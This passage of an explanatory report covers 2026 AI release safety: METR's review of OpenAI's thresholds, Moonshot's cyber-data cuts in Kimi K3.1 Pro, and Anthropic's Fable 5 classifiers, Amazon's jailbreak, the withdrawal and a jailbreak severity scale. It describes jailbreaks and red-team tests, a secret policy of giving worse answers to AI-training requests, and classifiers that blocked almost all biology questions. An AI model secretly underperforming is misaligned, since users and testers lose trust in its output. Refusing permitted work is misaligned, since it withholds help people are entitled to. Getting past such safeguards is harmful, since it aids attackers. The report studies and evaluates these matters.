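The change was important because OpenAI's threshold argument depended heavily on this skill. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, where a model must find the error in a laboratory procedure. Every model scored below the median expert's 42%. One recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA in the threshold decision because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. The new test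 also supported the conclusion, since o3 fell short of experts there too. Even so, two tests of troubleshooting are a narrow basis for an irreversible decision.

OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than those in the study. The review also did not cover the case of a biotechnology company extensively retraining the model for legitimate purposes and then publishing the result.

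METR also had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. It says its conclusions didn't change, but at the company's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. The reference concerned the criteria for High capability, the issue METR considered only partly resolved. The reviewers clearly improved OpenAI's measurements, but they couldn't show the public whether those measurements justified the release.

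### Removing dangerous material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Another way to make an open model safer is to prevent it from learning dangerous skills in the first place. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its own service in October 2026 and as open weights in November. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

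| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. It met that standard on this test, because the cuts lowered Kimi's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. The result looks much less cautious when compared with Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. K3 was also a recent baseline. A US government evaluation published by NIST, the standards agency, found that K3 had outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the open model most capable of cyberattacks as recently as June.

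The 81% is also a score for the released version, and Wallace and colleagues consider such scores inadequate. Anyone with enough computing power could train the model on hacking material again, and a worst-case study would measure how much of the lost 9.5 points came back. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's early training, the model still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

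Weighing Moonshot's decision properly also requires knowing how much the cuts hinder defenders, who use the same skills to find out which flaws are dangerous. The model remained very strong at general programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but that score doesn't show how well it does defensive security work.

These figures all came from Moonshot, and Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check them until it published the weights. About a month after it did, AISI tested the model on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify or jailbreak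 it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

AISI's result looks much worse than a fall from 90.5% to 81%. It shows that a model can pass a comparison with other open models and still break into a simulated company network. It doesn't prove that the cuts had no effect, because AISI tested only the released version. If AISI had tested the weights before Moonshot published them, the company could have reconsidered, but by December the finding could only help others prepare.

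It also affects decisions about closed models. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, when Anthropic was warning that other companies might release models of that class without safeguards against misuse. An open model of similar ability on these tests became available to attackers about five months later. Vetted access gave defenders a head start of roughly that length, but its value depended on how many flaws they could repair in time, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. Now that attackers can download Kimi, keeping Mythos 5 from the public prevents less harm than it did in June. On marginal risk alone, the case for a wider release is now stronger, although the danger from cyberattacks has grown.

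## Claude Fable 5: a release revised after an outside report

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users and Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. The government, Anthropic and many security professionals disagreed about how much this mattered, which depended on what the jailbroken model could do that other public models couldn't.

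### What the safeguards blocked

Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier blocked a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the service notified the user of the switch. This fallback inconveniences legitimate users less than a refusal does, so Anthropic could tolerate more false positives.

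In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attack code, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known users |
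| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on other companies' models. If a rival releases a model that finds harder flaws, some of Fable's high-risk work would then count as low-risk. The line is also hard to apply, because a request to search code doesn't show how hard the flaws will be to find.

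Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they block some that are probably harmless but miss fewer attacks. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches work that Anthropic didn't consider very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

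Users noticed how strict the filters were. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, citing the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked.

At first, Anthropic also had Fable secretly give worse answers to people who wanted help training leading language models. After a backlash, it openly switched these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The change was important for outside testers, who can't measure a model's ability if its developer may be secretly making its answers worse.

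### The evidence at launch

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that such a jailbreak wasn't easy to find, but 1,000 hours is only 25 working weeks of 40 hours. If 25 similar testers had each spent a week and failed, the method behind the 3/n rule would still give an upper limit of about 11% on the share of such testers who would succeed in a week. The announcement doesn't break the hours down by person, so the real limit could be higher or lower.

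The bounty result also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks such as Amazon's, so the two findings are compatible. But a reader could easily have misread the bounty result as showing that nobody could get past the safeguards at all.

AISI's test was less reassuring, because the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. One skilled team's partial success in a short time should probably count for more than many hours of failure by people whose skill is unknown. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing AISI's progress, but it released the model before AISI had finished the jailbreak or given up.

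Another outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. These were single requests, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting their approach, so Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could go back and retry whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks.

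The launch announcement's main evidence of usefulness was that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, included any attackers the classifiers caught, so their share isn't the false-positive rate. Still, most of the affected users were probably harmless. If 50 in every 1,000 sessions triggered a fallback and one in 1,000 was malicious, at least 49 of the 50 would have been false alarms.

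A rate close to 5% would be about 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's research system refused earlier in the year, although that system covered fewer subjects and had no fallback. The rate would also have been much higher for biologists, who would have seen a fallback almost every time they asked about their work.

Outsiders can measure false positives by sending a model harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice academic questions, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so any measured rate may soon be out of date. The company's 95% figure may also be out of date because it predates the new classifier.

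### From Amazon's report to the withdrawal

The first public claim of a jailbreak came from Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models. Shortly after the launch, he announced that he had got Fable to give useful information on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general public information. It said he had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. The screenshots he published couldn't show which model had answered, because Fable sent sensitive requests to Opus 4.8.

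Amazon's report had much greater consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its findings. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was personally in touch with the White House.

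Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but giving no details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

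The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order was badly matched to the danger, because it would have left American criminals with full access to Fable.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic about the problem. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate. But its motives matter less than its evidence, because other people could check the evidence.

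### What weaker models could do

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes repeating the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

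This comparison is the best evidence in the dispute because it indicates that Fable added almost no risk on these tasks. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so no government order could have stopped people who had downloaded it from using it to find the same flaws.

However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. According to Kahn, these were already known, which makes them a poor test of whether the jailbreak could get Fable to find flaws that weaker models would miss. To test that, researchers would have to use the same jailbreak on code with flaws that are much harder to find. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe such a test. It also doesn't report how often the weaker models succeeded or how much help they needed.

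Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and once worked at Microsoft, to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June.

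O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. His letter argued that models had been finding flaws and writing working attacks at superhuman levels since the previous year. Neither Stamos nor Moussouris was an Anthropic employee, but Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, and many of the letter's signers needed such models for their work.

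The administration used a different baseline. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. On this view, the threat depended on the underlying model's capability, so any gap in Fable's safeguards was alarming. Anthropic and its supporters judged the threat by what the jailbreak had actually gotten the model to do. Officials had good reason to worry that one gap might lead to others, but they would have needed evidence of a more serious jailbreak to show that this one was dangerous.

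### The return and the new classifier

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a limited set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". For a few days, some users had access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable, the public version, remained offline. This makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted Fable's safeguards. But the original order had taken Mythos away from vetted defenders to solve a problem that didn't affect them. They were already using Mythos without Fable's cyber safeguards, so a way past those safeguards gave them nothing new.

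The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the rest may be too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a modified version of the technique.

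A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's comparison could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but the new classifier probably changed which model answers such requests more than what an attacker could learn about easy flaws. It could still make it harder for attackers to find the more difficult flaws that only Fable can find.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. It lists debugging among the benign uses its classifiers aren't supposed to block. Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong if stopping the particular technique counts as a meaningful fix, but right that the change would make the model less useful.

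Under the net-value model, the change looks like a poor trade if the flaws in the report are typical of what the jailbreak could find, because the change reduced the benefit of the release and removed almost no uplift. It would look better if the jailbreak could also have found harder flaws. Anthropic had another reason to make the change, which was to get its model back on the market.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its opinion is awkward for the administration that had ordered the controls. But Anthropic, which benefits from that opinion, made it public without the test results.

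As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised selected government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with help from its engineers. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. These commitments may matter more than the classifier. If officials had already tested Fable's safeguards themselves, they could have compared Amazon's report with their own results.

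### Looser biology safeguards

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic made its safeguards less restrictive. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which requests are dangerous, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and then retrained the classifier. Users could now get Fable's help with topics such as laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons.

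The 85% reduction means that about 15 of every 100 requests that used to trigger a fallback still do, but it doesn't show what share of all biology questions still trigger one. Most of the reduction must have come from false positives, because Fable had been blocking almost the whole subject. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it didn't publish before-and-after rates for those. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

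Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. The company has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals looser biology safeguards on other Claude models.

Launching with very broad safeguards and narrowing them later was a defensible way to release a hosted model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. The broad safeguards disadvantaged people in biology and medicine, for whom Fable was little better than the older model for its first two months.

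### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, officials and the company had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began to develop one, and published a draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

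- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get an initial level. If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor can't lower the initial level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick remedy. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of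 attack is CJS-4, and a database attack that anyone could copy from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the severity is lower today because attackers can find the flaw without the model.

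This makes sense for Log4Shell, because defenders have had years to install the patch. It makes less sense when several new models can all find a flaw that nobody has patched. A jailbreak of any one of them would then score zero for capability gain, even though attackers could do a great deal of damage by exploiting the flaw. The scale has this weakness because it is based on marginal risk.

Adding the scores creates another problem, because a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A famous, easy trick that helps attackers only slightly could end up at the same level as a secret technique that helps them greatly. The assessor can correct some of these cases by raising the level, but doing so is optional.

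Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. That was Anthropic's main argument in the June dispute, and the scale settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour by making it the first test. This doesn't make the test wrong, and Amazon helped to develop the scale, but the administration might have chosen a different baseline. The test also takes time because somebody has to run the comparison with other models, and in June officials decided within about a day of Amazon's call.

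In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises how well its safeguards have held up has a reason to give a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals and, eventually, an outside organisation to do the grading.

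The scale seems to be spreading, though four months after the first draft it was still a proposal, not an established standard. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's axes. The system was compared to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named as a partner in its draft, so the idea now has wider support among developers.

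### Whether the safeguards or the government failed

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) called Fable the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and said that someone had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. It fairly describes how quickly people found gaps, but it treats any bypass as a failure of the whole system. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, let alone every minor one.

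Outsiders also couldn't have checked Anthropic's defence in June. Anthropic said that Amazon's jailbreak had only reached the safety margin, where the blocked work isn't very dangerous, but it didn't publish a detailed list of what belonged in each category until July. A developer that can define the margin after a jailbreak can describe almost any embarrassing result as harmless. That will be harder now that the categories are public.

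The best independent evidence for the safeguards came after Fable's return. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI tested the revised Fable, so the results can't show how the June version would have done. Holding in one test also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

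The case that the government overreacted is stronger. The order took two models offline over outputs that anyone could get elsewhere, and nobody has published evidence that the jailbreak led to anything worse. Politics may also have played a part. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer may have helped provoke the controls.

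Still, officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had spent the spring warning that Mythos-class models could be dangerous if misused, and a major cloud company was now telling them that the safeguards had a flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A short pause for testing would have been a reasonable precaution with a hosted model. It wouldn't have required export controls or taken Mythos away from the defenders who were using it to repair software.

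Outside testing worked in one respect, because Amazon found something that testers hadn't been looking for in over 1,000 hours of bounty work. But the finding reached the White House before anyone had agreed on how serious it was. Anthropic has since opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. However, the channel doesn't pay for reports. As of August, people who found a way past the company's biological safeguards still had to join a restricted bounty programme and keep their findings confidential, even after a fix.
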